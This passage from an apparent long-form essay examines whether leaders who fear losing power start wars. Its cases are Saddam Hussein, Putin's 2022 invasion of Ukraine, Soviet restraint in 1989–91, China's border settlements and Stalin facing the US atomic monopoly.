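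In late February coalition troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours. Then the revolt that Saddam had feared for more than a decade broke out. Shia rebels in the south and Kurds in the north took most of Iraq's provincial capitals in March. Bush had publicly encouraged Iraqis to remove their president, but his government gave the rebels no military help. *Hope, Not a Policy* argues that American officials wanted Saddam gone but did not make removing him their policy, because they feared that Iraq would become even less stable. They planned to hit him as hard as possible and then contain him with sanctions and the threat of force. Enough of the Republican Guard had survived to crush both uprisings, and its soldiers killed tens of thousands of people.

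A statistical model put Saddam's risk of forcible removal after this defeat at about 85 percent a year, based on the fates of other leaders in comparable circumstances. He ruled for another twelve years. At those odds, about one leader in seven would survive the first year, so his doing so is consistent with the model. But the model could not account for how his victims' revolt helped him. Many Sunni officers who might have blamed him for the defeat feared a Shia government more, and the Republican Guard had good reason to expect revenge if he fell.

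In a speech in July 1997, Saddam counted both wars as victories. He reminded his listeners that the Iranians had wanted to bring down his government and that he was still there. The first war had left Iraq deep in debt, and the second had brought sanctions that impoverished most of its people, so it was ridiculous to call them victories for the country. His claim suggests that he measured success by whether he kept his office.

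Saddam lost power when the United States invaded in March 2003. *Iraq versus the United States* argues that by then he was willing to concede most American demands, and that he chose to fight only when it became clear that Washington would accept nothing less than the end of his regime. American soldiers captured him in December, and the new Iraqi government hanged him three years later.

### What he misjudged

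In 1980 Saddam thought he could stop the war when he chose. He planned for a few weeks of fighting against a divided Iran, and did not plan for Khomeini refusing to make peace. He also misjudged who would intervene, but that mistake worked in his favour. The Gulf monarchies lent him tens of billions of dollars because they feared Iran more than they disliked him. The United States gave him intelligence and $3.2 billion in credit guarantees for food. Without this help, he might well have lost the war.

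That experience prepared Saddam poorly for 1990. He had invaded one neighbour with little international punishment. He had also used chemical weapons, and *The Chemical Threat in Iraq's Motives for the Kuwait Invasion* (The Trench, 2013) suggests that the lack of protest must have convinced his government that it could use them legitimately. Chardell shows that he knew the Soviet Union would probably not protect him again and that he expected American hostility. He seems to have thought that holding all of Kuwait would make an attack on Iraq less likely. Instead, the occupation led Saudi Arabia to admit hundreds of thousands of American troops, and Egypt and Syria sent soldiers to fight beside them.

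He also expected the Americans to give up if the fighting became bloody. According to the Iraqi transcript of their July meeting, he told Glaspie that her society could not accept ten thousand dead in one battle. Fewer than four hundred Americans died in the war, about half of them in accidents.

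## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022: a disputed case

Vladimir Putin had led Russia for 22 years when he sent about 190,000 troops into Ukraine on 24 February 2022. He commanded one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, his best-known opponent was in prison, and he had changed the constitution in 2020 so that he could stay in office until 2036. Yet in one well-known explanation of the war, he feared for his regime, much as Saddam had feared subversion from Iran. Other scholars blame NATO's expansion, Putin's imperial beliefs or bad intelligence.

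### Putin's position before the invasion

In September 2021, 63% of Russians approved of Putin, which was close to his lowest rating, and only 48% thought the country was on the right track. Інше ТВ's *Чверть росіян відчувають гордість від війни* (2026) reports these figures from a talk by Alexei Levinson of the Levada Center, Russia's main independent pollster.

Russians may have been afraid to give pollsters an honest answer. Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* with an experiment that hides each person's opinion. They showed one random group a list of three politicians and another group the same list plus Putin, and asked only how many each person supported. The difference between the two averages gives Putin's support. In January 2015 the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implied 81% support, close to the 86% found by asking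 directly. In 2020–21 his support was 63–69% in direct questions but only 40–54% in the list experiments.

The researchers could not tell how much of this gap came from Russians hiding their dislike of Putin out of fear and how much came from a fault in the method. The lists also put Fidel Castro's support at 34% in 2021, against 56% from a direct question, and Russians had no obvious reason to lie about a dead foreign leader. Putin had certainly become less popular since 2015. Even so, the lowest estimate of his support was about twice that of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in the same surveys, although the lists may have understated Navalny's support too.

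Russian security agents poisoned Navalny in August 2020. When he returned from medical treatment abroad in January 2021, the police arrested him and then detained many of the people who protested. Later that year, courts banned his organisation as extremist and ordered Memorial, Russia's oldest civic organisation, to close. The government probably went this far because it was worried about its opponents. But the repression worked, and by the end of 2021 nobody was leading protests that could have threatened Putin.

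No group of officials or generals was visibly working against Putin either, though outsiders would be unlikely to see a plot in such a closed state. The officials around him seem to have been more dependent on him than disloyal. Three days before the invasion, he made his Security Council discuss Ukraine on television. According to *Plan Z* (Hughes, 2023), a survey of the debate over the war's causes, only three of the officials present reportedly knew he was planning a full-scale attack.

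Putin thus faced no near threat to his office, meaning one that a leader expects to remove him within months or a few years unless he acts. He may still have seen a distant threat to his regime, meaning a development that could make his system of rule harder to maintain later, perhaps under a successor. The simple form of gambling for survival requires a near threat, because peace must be almost as bad for the leader as defeat.

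In an invented example, an autocrat has a 2% chance of falling in any year, and so an 82% chance of lasting ten years. He believes that a neighbour's example will raise the risk to 5% a year after the fifth year, which lowers his chance of lasting the decade to 70%. Winning a war would restore the 82%, while losing would leave him with a 40% chance. War then improves his prospects only if he has a better than 70% chance of winning, whereas the doomed ruler in the earlier example needed only a one-in-eight chance. A distant threat can therefore lead to war, but only if the leader is fairly sure he will win.

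### Ukraine as an example to Russians

In *What Putin Fears Most*, published two days before the full-scale invasion, Person and McFaul (2022) argue that Putin feared Ukrainian democracy and used NATO as an excuse. Putin regarded Ukrainians as a people with the same culture and history as Russians. If Ukrainians could choose their own leaders and prosper, Russians might ask why they needed an autocrat.

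Their main evidence is the timing of Russia's complaints about NATO. In 2000 Putin said Russia might join the alliance one day. He barely reacted in 2002 when NATO announced a plan to admit Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and that May he called Ukraine's relations with NATO a matter for those two partners. He became more hostile after a popular uprising in Georgia in 2003 and another in Ukraine in 2004, when hundreds of thousands of people protested against a falsified election and kept his preferred candidate, Viktor Yanukovych, from power. In December 2011 Russians held their largest protests since 1991, also over a fraudulent election. In February 2014 a second Ukrainian uprising drove out Yanukovych, who had since become president, and Putin then seized Crimea.

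The pattern is real but less neat than Person and McFaul suggest. Russia invaded Georgia nearly five years after the Georgian uprising but only four months after NATO promised Georgia and Ukraine eventual membership. The uprisings also replaced governments over which Russia had some influence with ones that wanted to join the West, so a leader worried only about NATO would have disliked the uprisings too. In *What Putin Fights For*, Doris and Graham reply to Person and McFaul that Putin and the Russian elite saw democracy and NATO expansion as parts of the same Western effort to contain Russia, and that each made the other look worse.

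The fear of uprisings was probably sincere. A 2019 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which Hughes quotes, found that many Russian strategists considered domestic instability the country's greatest threat and expected foreigners to stir it up. But Ukraine in 2021 was hardly a dangerous example yet. Its income per head was less than half of Russia's, corruption was still a serious problem, and its last revolution was almost eight years in the past. There had been more recent unrest in Belarus in 2020 and Kazakhstan in January 2022. Both rulers survived with Russian help, which may have reminded Putin of the danger but also showed him that he could deal with it by much smaller means than an invasion.

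### NATO, empire and a stronger Ukraine

John Mearsheimer, the best-known supporter of the NATO explanation, calls the invasion a war of self-defence that almost any Russian leader would have started. Ukraine is a large, flat country that invaders have crossed to reach Russia, and he argues that Russia could not let a hostile alliance take it over. Stephen Walt and several other scholars who explain wars by the balance of power broadly agree.

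Rivera (2024), in *Orthodoxy, Empire, and Security*, also thinks Putin feared an attack, but from Ukraine. The Ukrainian government had pledged to recover Crimea, and its army was slowly getting stronger, so Putin expected a later war to be harder to win. Rivera adds that Putin could have removed this danger by returning Crimea, but did not want to because he considered Russians and Ukrainians one people and thought Russia could not remain a great power without Ukraine.

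James Goldgeier and Brian Taylor argue in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War* that such beliefs mainly explain the invasion. They see it as an attempt to rebuild Russian greatness by bringing Ukraine under Russian control.

These explanations lead to different expectations about the war. The table draws partly on Hughes, who compares what several of them imply about Russia's diplomacy, forces and aims.

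| Explanation | When Russia should attack | What it should want | How it should behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of democracy | After a democratic breakthrough, or as Ukraine begins to prosper | A friendly autocracy in Kyiv | Use talks as cover, then remove the government |
| Fear of NATO | When Ukraine is close to joining | A neutral Ukraine | Bargain seriously and accept neutrality if offered |
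| Fear of Ukraine's army | Before Ukraine becomes much stronger | A disarmed Ukraine | Destroy Ukraine's forces |
| Imperial belief | When conquest looks feasible | Control or annexation | Absorb territory and suppress Ukrainian identity |
| Overconfidence | When advisers promise an easy victory | Any of the above | Prepare for a very short war |

### What Russia planned to do in Ukraine

Russian orders since made public are strong evidence against the idea that Putin wanted only neutrality. Hughes describes a plan to kill or capture Ukraine's leaders, using special forces already in Kyiv or troops flown to an airport just outside it. The Russians meant to occupy the capital within 72 hours and to be policing a largely defeated country within ten days. Pro-Russian members of parliament would form a government, and many participants in the 2014 revolution would be tried and executed.

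Mearsheimer objects that 190,000 soldiers could never have conquered a country of more than 40 million people. That force was too small to conquer a country that fought back, but the Russian planners expected the Ukrainian army to give up, and American intelligence agencies also expected Kyiv to fall. Hughes concedes that a government worried about NATO might want to replace Ukraine's leaders to keep the country out of the alliance for good, so the plan does not entirely rule out a security motive.

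The diplomacy before the war also fits that motive badly. Ukraine was not close to joining NATO in 2021, and Russia's occupation of Ukrainian land already gave members a reason to keep Ukraine out. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, says he told Putin privately that Ukraine would not join in the next thirty years. Putin replied that Ukraine and Belarus should not be independent states. Someone who sees the invasion as preventive could answer that Scholz could not bind his successors, which is a commitment problem. But a danger thirty years away hardly explains an invasion that month. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, has also reported that a Kremlin negotiator had obtained Ukraine's agreement to stay out of NATO and that Putin invaded anyway, though nobody has publicly confirmed this.

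Hughes's evidence is much less useful for separating fear of democracy from imperial belief, and he does not claim that it can do so. Either motive would lead Putin to overthrow the Ukrainian government. But a puppet government would have been enough to remove the democratic example, without annexing any territory. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, reported from unpublished intelligence that Russia planned to annex Ukraine by August 2022. In September, Russia formally annexed the provinces where it had a substantial foothold, about 15% of the country. This evidence favours the imperial explanation, though by September Putin's first plan had failed and he may have wanted something to show for the war.

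### Why the war came in 2022

Most of these motives had existed for years. Julian Waller, whose argument Hughes summarizes, points out that NATO, nationalism and fear for the regime don't easily explain why Putin invaded in 2022 instead of 2017, 2019 or 2021. The growth of Ukraine's army made each year a worse time to attack than the one before, as Russia's growth had for the German generals before 1914, but it doesn't explain the choice of 2022 either.

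Waller puts more weight on Putin himself. Strict isolation during the pandemic cut him off from most of his officials, and he saw Ukraine mainly through reports from the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic intelligence agency, which were very optimistic about how many Ukrainian officials would cooperate. In the autumn of 2021 Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the Security Council, told the director of the CIA that Russia's forces now rivalled America's. The American ambassador, who was there, summed up Patrushev's attitude as "We can do this. We're back."

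Overconfidence helps explain why Putin accepted a full-scale war after eight years of limited fighting, but it doesn't establish what he wanted. A leader who expects to win in three days might go to war over a distant threat, which makes the fear-of-democracy account more plausible than it first looks. The same confidence would also have encouraged a man who simply wanted Ukraine. Historians have Saddam's tapes but nothing comparable from Putin's meetings, so for now they rely on speeches, leaked orders and associates who talk anonymously. On that evidence, fear of democracy probably contributed to Putin's long hostility to Ukraine, and imperial belief better explains how much of the country he tried to take. Like Saddam when he invaded Iran, Putin was not gambling for survival in the strict sense.

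### Putin's hold on power since the invasion

The invasion made Putin more popular. Elinder, Erixson and Hammar (2026), in *The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments*, compared Levada's survey from the week before the invasion with the one it finished in early April. Approval of Putin had risen by 13 percentage points, although it showed no clear change in Moscow. More Russians were also optimistic about the future, and fewer wanted to emigrate.

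Russia had meanwhile made it a crime to spread "fakes" about the army and detained thousands of protesters (The Moscow Times, 2022). A list experiment in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) suggested that a significant share of Russians hid their views, but the Castro result is a reason to be careful with that method. Elinder and colleagues provide a better check by showing that approval fell when Putin called up reservists in September 2022, so some people were still willing to tell pollsters they were unhappy. Approval recovered within months. None of this shows that Putin invaded to become more popular, but he did get some of the benefits a diversionary war is supposed to bring.

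The war also produced the most serious armed challenge of Putin's rule. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, had built his Wagner company into a private army by recruiting tens of thousands of prisoners to fight in Ukraine. He blamed the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, for Wagner's losses, and in June 2023 the ministry ordered his men to sign contracts with it, which would have ended his independence. On the night of 23 June his men crossed into Russia. They took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft. Putin called the mutiny treason. Prigozhin turned the column back about 200 kilometres from the capital after the president of Belarus arranged a deal, and two months later he died in a plane crash.

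Hardly any soldiers joined the mutiny, but few tried to stop it either. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not Putin. His quarrel with Shoigu would probably not have become so dangerous without the war. Putin responded by strengthening the forces that protect him. Origo's *Itt a lista* (2026) reports that he gave tanks and heavy weapons to the National Guard, a force of more than 350,000 under his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov.

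Putin's position had weakened somewhat by 2026. Levada measured his approval at 84% in November 2025 (Levada, *Рейтинги ноября 2025 года*, 2025). It fell to 74% in June 2026, during a fuel shortage, the lowest since the invasion (Fraza, *Рейтинг схвалення Путіна в РФ впав до мінімуму від початку війни*, 2026), but was back at 80% by September. The state pollster, VTsIOM, recorded a 12-point fall between December and April and then changed its method, after which the figure rose slightly (Zadorozhnyy, *After Putin approval rating hits wartime low, Russia's state pollster revises methodology*, 2026).

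Reports about the elite are harder to assess. In the spring, several newspapers cited an unnamed European intelligence agency that said Putin feared a coup and had installed surveillance in the homes of close staff. The Week's *Is Putin's chokehold on Russia slipping?* quotes a commentator who suspects the agency wanted to make Russian officials paranoid. The Guardian interviewed people around Putin and found deep disappointment with him. But most analysts thought he was still in control, according to Skai's *Υπάρχει βαθιά απογοήτευση απέναντί του* (2026).

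The public does not seem to be forcing Putin to continue the war. In Levinson's figures, at least 85% of young Russians would support a decision by Putin to end the fighting, as would 52% of men over 65, the most warlike group. If he also returned the occupied land, support would drop to between 43% and 50% among the young and to 30% or less among people over 65. He could therefore probably stop where his army stands without losing public support, though officials and officers who had staked their careers on victory might be less forgiving.

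### How nuclear weapons limited the response

On the morning of the invasion, Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences greater than any in its history, and three days later he put his nuclear forces on alert. President Joe Biden refused to send American troops, saying a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. In March, NATO rejected Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone because NATO pilots would have had to shoot at Russian aircraft. For more than two years, the United States barred Ukraine from firing American missiles at targets inside Russia.

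NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, so nuclear weapons were not the only reason for this caution. They also did not prevent a strong response. Rivera notes that the European Union armed a country at war for the first time, and that NATO decided to expand its rapid-response force from 40,000 troops to 300,000 and invited Finland and Sweden to join. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops even occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, and Putin did not use a nuclear weapon.

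Still, no foreign army is likely to march on Moscow and depose Putin, as the Americans deposed Saddam Hussein in 2003. If Putin loses the war in Ukraine, he will mainly have other Russians to fear. When defeat is less dangerous for a leader, he can gain from a war with lower odds of victory. If the autocrat in the earlier example had a 60% chance of surviving the decade after a defeat instead of 40%, he would gain from a war he had slightly less than an even chance of winning.

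## Regimes in danger that did not go to war

The rulers described so far were all included because they went to war, which creates what social scientists call a selection problem. A researcher who looks for fear of losing power among rulers who started wars will usually find some, since few governments lack enemies. But those cases can't show how often fearful rulers start wars, because they leave out the ones who didn't.

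A hypothetical set of records covers 1,000 years of rule, counting each ruler's year in office separately. Rulers expected to fall in 200 of those years and started wars in ten of them. They felt safe in the other 800 and started wars in 40. The rate is 5% in both groups, so fear made no difference. A book about the ten frightened rulers would still contain ten persuasive stories of a man who feared for his power and attacked a neighbour. It would contain the same ten stories if the secure rulers had started 80 wars instead of 40, even though frightened rulers would then have been only half as likely to attack as secure ones.

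Governments that stay at peace also leave fewer records. Argentina's commanders testified under oath because they had lost a war, and historians can listen to Saddam's meetings because American forces captured the tapes. A threatened government that avoids war rarely has to explain its decision. Even the governments on the list sometimes feared for their survival without going to war, as Austria-Hungary's did in 1912–13.

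Cases of restraint cannot show how often endangered regimes go to war either, because an author can pick them just as selectively as cases of war. They can show that danger to a regime is not enough to cause a war, and they allow a closer look at what a war would have done for the people in danger. The most useful cases are those where the government had an army it could have used.

### The Soviet Union from 1989 to 1991

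Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe, then the Communist Party lost its hold on power, and finally the country dissolved. The Soviet Union did not attack another country during this time, although it had thousands of nuclear weapons and, in 1990, still had several hundred thousand soldiers in Eastern Europe.

Earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks to save communist governments in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. According to *Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, popular opposition in these countries was no deeper in 1989 than in the earlier crises, but Soviet policy had changed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since 1985, was trying to reform it through perestroika. In July 1986 he told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia would no longer work.

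Savranskaya, in *The Logic of 1989*, finds no sign that anyone at a high level ever discussed using force against the opposition in Eastern Europe, and the memoirs of Gorbachev's hardline critics do not mention one. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that he and Gorbachev had come under pressure to repeat the interventions of 1953, 1956 and 1968, but the pressure seems to have been mainly warnings about what losing the region would mean.

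In February 1989, Gorbachev's experts at the Bogomolov Institute, which studied the socialist countries, advised that intervening by force in Eastern Europe would end perestroika and lose the Soviet Union the world's trust. They also advised that force could not prevent the collapse of the systems there, so even an adviser who cared only about keeping the allies had little reason to recommend it.

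The Soviet government also had more urgent problems at home. On the day the Berlin Wall opened, the Politburo discussed the economy and the Baltic republics, where independence movements were growing, and did not bring up Germany.

Gaidar's *The Soviet Collapse* explains the restraint mainly by the need for money. Soviet cities depended on imported grain, which the country paid for with oil. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped limiting production to protect the oil price. Its output rose fourfold within six months and the price collapsed, which cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year. The Soviet government borrowed to fill the gap. In 1989 it sought a large loan from a group of 300 banks, but only five were willing to take part.

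That left Western governments. Gaidar estimates that Gorbachev needed at least $100 billion from them and argues that they would have lent nothing if Soviet troops had crushed Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement. When Soviet forces tried to restore control of the Baltic republics in January 1991, Western governments made clear that Gorbachev could lose the credits.

Gaidar had a personal interest in this account, because he ran Russia's economic reforms after the collapse and was answering Russians who blamed reformers for ruining a healthy country. Also, no one had firmly offered Gorbachev the $100 billion he needed. But the food shortage was real enough to frighten people close to Gorbachev. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in March 1991 that famine might come by June.

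Savranskaya puts more weight on Gorbachev's beliefs. He hoped to integrate his country into a "common European home", and he thought it would be safer among friendly, reforming neighbours than behind a belt of unwilling allies. Western leaders made this easier to believe. In September 1989 Margaret Thatcher told him that Britain would not push Eastern Europe away from communism, and passed on an assurance from President Bush that the United States would do nothing to threaten Soviet security. Unlike Saddam, who took almost any American assurance as a trick, Gorbachev believed the ones he received, so he saw no foreign attacker he needed to strike first.

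Gorbachev's beliefs and his shortage of money both gave him reason for restraint, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The men who tried to overthrow him offer a partial test, since they did not share his hopes for Europe. On 19 August 1991, while he was on holiday in Crimea, eight officials led by his vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, declared a state of emergency. They included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB. Several republics were due to sign a treaty the next day that would have taken much of the central government's power.

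The 1991 Soviet coup plotters thought the state was in danger. The State Committee for the State of Emergency's *The Putsch Addresses the Soviet People* (1991) said a "mortal danger" hung over the country. It blamed extremists who wanted to break up the Soviet Union, and warned of hunger and a collapsing economy. Only a few lines concerned foreigners, complaining that some people abroad wanted to move Soviet borders or put parts of the country under international control. In a message to world leaders, included in the Los Angeles Times' *Yanayev's Statement on Taking Power From Gorbachev* (1991), Yanayev promised to respect existing treaties and not to interfere in other countries.

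Public promises are weak evidence, because men who have just seized power want other governments to stay calm. But Yazov had opposed using force beyond Soviet borders as late as 1990, and a war would have done nothing about the dangers the plotters named. Defeating a foreign army would not have persuaded Lithuanians to stay in the Soviet Union, and a war with the West would have stopped the grain shipments and probably ended in nuclear destruction. As Gaidar points out, the plotters could not solve the problem by force even at home, since a loyal division might have cleared the demonstrators from Moscow but could not have fed the city. The coup collapsed within three days, so nobody knows what its leaders would have tried later.

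These governments were still willing to use force. Soviet troops entered Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, in January 1990 after attacks on Armenians there, and the operation caused hundreds of casualties. A year later, troops killed civilians in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Engelsberg Ideas' *The swift death of Gorbachev's USSR* calls such uses of force sporadic. Soviet leaders used force inside the country, where they saw the danger. Their nuclear weapons protected them from invasion but not from creditors, strikers or the republics' parliaments.

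The end of the Soviet state also ruined fewer powerful people than one might expect. Boris Yeltsin and other leaders of republics became presidents of independent countries, and many officials continued their careers in the new states. Gorbachev resigned in December 1991 and lived as a private citizen until his death in 2022. He could not have been sure of that in advance, but he had much more to lose from a war than a ruler who expects prison or death with or without one.

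### China's bargains with its neighbours

The Soviet leaders had nothing to gain from fighting their neighbours. In several of its worst crises, China's Communist government could benefit from helping its neighbours, and it gave up land in return for their cooperation. Fravel made this argument about China in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), five years before his study of Argentina and Turkey. He found that China had usually done the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts, and called the result "diversionary peace".

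Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes between the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 and 2005.

| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland (Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Land frontier | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 17 |

The two totals of 17 cover different disputes. Britain and Portugal agreed to return Hong Kong and Macao without China conceding any land, while China's offers to India and Bhutan had not produced a settlement. In most of the compromises, China accepted less than half of the disputed territory.

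A government usually does best to leave a territorial dispute open, because it avoids the risks of war and nobody can accuse it of giving land away. A rebellion near the border makes delay much more harmful, because the neighbour can shelter and arm the rebels or help to stop them. More than half of China's territory consists of borderlands where Tibetans, Uighurs, Mongols and other minorities live, and the new government had few officials there. When its control weakened, a neighbour's help against rebels could matter more than a claim to mountain pasture.

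The settlement with Nepal shows the exchange most clearly. Nepal asked for border talks in 1956, and China put them off. By early 1959 a revolt had spread through Tibet, which borders Nepal, and perhaps more than 50,000 rebels controlled most of the region outside its main towns and roads. That August, Chinese troops chasing rebels clashed with Indian soldiers. In September the Politburo decided to seek a negotiated settlement with India, and in October Premier Zhou Enlai told a visiting Nepalese minister that China was ready to talk. At a ten-day meeting in January 1960, China's leaders agreed on "give and take" with India and on quick settlements with Nepal and Burma.

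Nepal's prime minister, Bishweshwar Koirala, went to Beijing in March and reached a preliminary agreement based on the customary line of control. China received 6% of the 2,476 square kilometres in dispute and half of Mount Everest, while Nepal kept most of the grazing land and passes. China also obtained rules on cross-border movement and permission to carry out limited military operations against Tibetan rebels in Nepal. According to army regulations from that May, China wanted these terms because it had to stabilize both sides of its south-western frontier.

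China made similar offers after later crises. In early 1962 it was recovering from the Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign that had contributed to a famine in which 20 to 30 million people died. That spring more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union, and violent protests broke out near the border. China then opened talks with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan, all of which it had turned away before. In the 1990s, during separatist violence in Xinjiang, it gave up most of its claim to 28,000 square kilometres of mountains in Tajikistan and kept about 1,000. Neighbouring governments helped China in return. For example, Kazakhstan sent back suspected separatists and closed newspapers.

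The crisis of 1989 threatened the party more directly. The army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing that June, Western countries imposed sanctions, and communist governments were falling in Europe. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, told his colleagues to stay calm and get on with practical work. He believed the party's survival depended on economic growth, which required foreign capital and markets. Before the crisis, China had insisted on settling the whole Soviet border at once. Afterwards it accepted an agreement on the eastern part alone, which gave it 52% of the disputed areas there. Gorbachev had already accepted one of China's main demands in 1986, so the crisis probably sped up this settlement more than it caused it.

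An alternative explanation is that China settled with small neighbours to strengthen itself against large rivals, first India or the Soviet Union and later the United States. Fravel replies that China approached Burma, Nepal and India in late 1959 and early 1960, before the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in July 1960. His reply is convincing for the Tibetan case, especially since China offered a compromise to India itself, but less so for 1962, when dangers at home and abroad grew together. India was setting up posts on disputed land, and Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was mobilizing for an attack on the mainland. A government that worried only about foreign enemies would also have wanted quiet on its other borders.

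Fravel admits that his theory leaves three compromises unexplained, including one in 2004 over river islands on the Russian border. It also fails to predict China's behaviour in the Cultural Revolution of 1966–69, when the country was in chaos but its government offered no concessions. He argues that China's leaders had created the chaos deliberately and that the foreign ministry had largely stopped working. Both points are fair, but they make the theory harder to test, because a scholar can decide afterwards which kinds of turmoil count as a threat to the regime.

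China's war with India in October 1962 is a more serious problem. In April 1960 Zhou had offered to recognize India's position in the east of their border if Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru accepted Chinese control of Aksai Chin in the west. Nehru refused. China tried several times in 1962 to reopen talks, and attacked when India would not agree to talks without conditions. Fravel sees the attack as an attempt to force India to negotiate. If so, the same fear for Tibet helped lead China to a bargain with Nepal and a war with India, depending on whether the neighbour would make a deal. Saddam later faced a similar choice with Iran, which accepted his concessions in 1975 under the shah but gave him no such chance under Khomeini.

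The 2005 article does not examine how disputes began or escalated, so it cannot show whether insecurity made China more peaceful overall. *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (Fravel 2008) also examines escalation and still concludes that China had used force less often than many scholars would expect.

China could accept these bargains because the land mattered little to most of its people and its neighbours were too weak to respond to a concession by demanding more. It offered nothing on Taiwan, where a concession would have damaged the party's claim to have unified the nation. It also had little reason to compromise over distant islands, because nobody there could help it control Tibet or Xinjiang. Fravel (2015) found in *Things Fall Apart* that China's good relations with its neighbours had begun to worsen as it asserted its claims at sea.

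### Stalin and the American atomic monopoly

In August 1945, the danger to Joseph Stalin's regime came from abroad rather than from a revolt, and no concession he could offer would have removed it. The United States had just destroyed two Japanese cities with two atomic bombs, and no other country could build one. The historian David Holloway explains in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin believed the attack on Hiroshima was aimed at the Soviet Union as much as at Japan.

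Later that month Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, his former secret police chief, in charge. Stalin gave the programme enormous resources even though the war had devastated the country. Soviet intelligence already had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American bomb, and Soviet scientists copied the American design for their first test.

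Stalin meanwhile acted as if the bomb hardly mattered. He said publicly in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. His diplomats took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe. Stalin wanted to ensure that the United States "did not derive political benefit from that monopoly", as Holloway put it (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Concessions made out of fear would have given the Americans good reason to threaten him again. The urgency of his own bomb programme suggests that he was much more worried than he showed.

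Stalin also had fairly good information about the danger. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and thanks to Fuchs the Soviet government knew that the arsenal was small. According to Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded in May 1949 that even atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Stalin also kept a large army in Central Europe, and the Americans had to assume that it would advance west if they bombed the Soviet Union.

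That army could threaten Paris but not the factories in Tennessee and Washington State that made the material for American bombs. The Soviet Union had no bombers that could fly there and back and no navy that could carry an invasion across the Atlantic. If Stalin had attacked in Europe, he would have left the monopoly intact and given the Americans their best reason to use their bombs. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 but did not order his forces to shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949.

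Waiting was also likely to improve his position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he saw a 5% chance each year of an American atomic attack and expected to need four years to build his own bomb. His regime would then have about an 81% chance of surviving those four years (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Starting a war would have made sense only if he thought his regime had a better chance than that of surviving it. A state that expects to fall further behind every year cannot make this calculation, because it has no date by which it expects the danger to end.

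The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. It was the ninth nuclear explosion and the first outside American control, according to Carnegie Council (2010).

### American proposals for a preventive war

Since time favoured Stalin, it was the United States that had a motive for preventive war. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of attacking the Soviet Union before it could launch an atomic attack became widespread after 1945 and influenced military planning. Its supporters were often cryptic about it because many Americans believed that their country should never strike first.

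American advocates of preventive war grew bolder after the Soviet atomic test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later Major General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if given the order, and the Air Force suspended him. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument behind such remarks for ordinary readers: American superiority would never be as great again, and a couple of hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to destroy the centres of American industry, however large the American stockpile grew.

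This reasoning was close to that of the German generals in 1914, and it rested on a more accurate forecast. President Harry Truman still rejected preventive war, calling it a weapon of dictators in a broadcast that September.

He also had practical reasons to refuse. The report of May 1949 implied that an atomic attack would begin a long war without winning it, and that Soviet troops might occupy Western Europe in the meantime. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that Truman received in April 1950, held that a surprise attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender and would be repugnant to many Americans. Paul Nitze, the State Department official behind the paper, wanted a large military build-up instead. The chapter *NSC-68*, from the book *America's Cold Warrior*, recounts that Truman held back until the Korean War broke out that June and then approved the build-up, tripling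 the defence budget for the following year.

Because the moral and military reasons led to the same decision, we cannot tell whether either would have been enough alone. The failure of the proposals before 1949, when the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with, is easier to explain. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out that guesses about how soon other countries could build a bomb strongly influenced policy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Officials who believed these forecasts saw no need to decide yet. They learned of the Soviet bomb only from radioactive dust that an American aircraft collected after the test.

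## How often insecure leaders start conflicts

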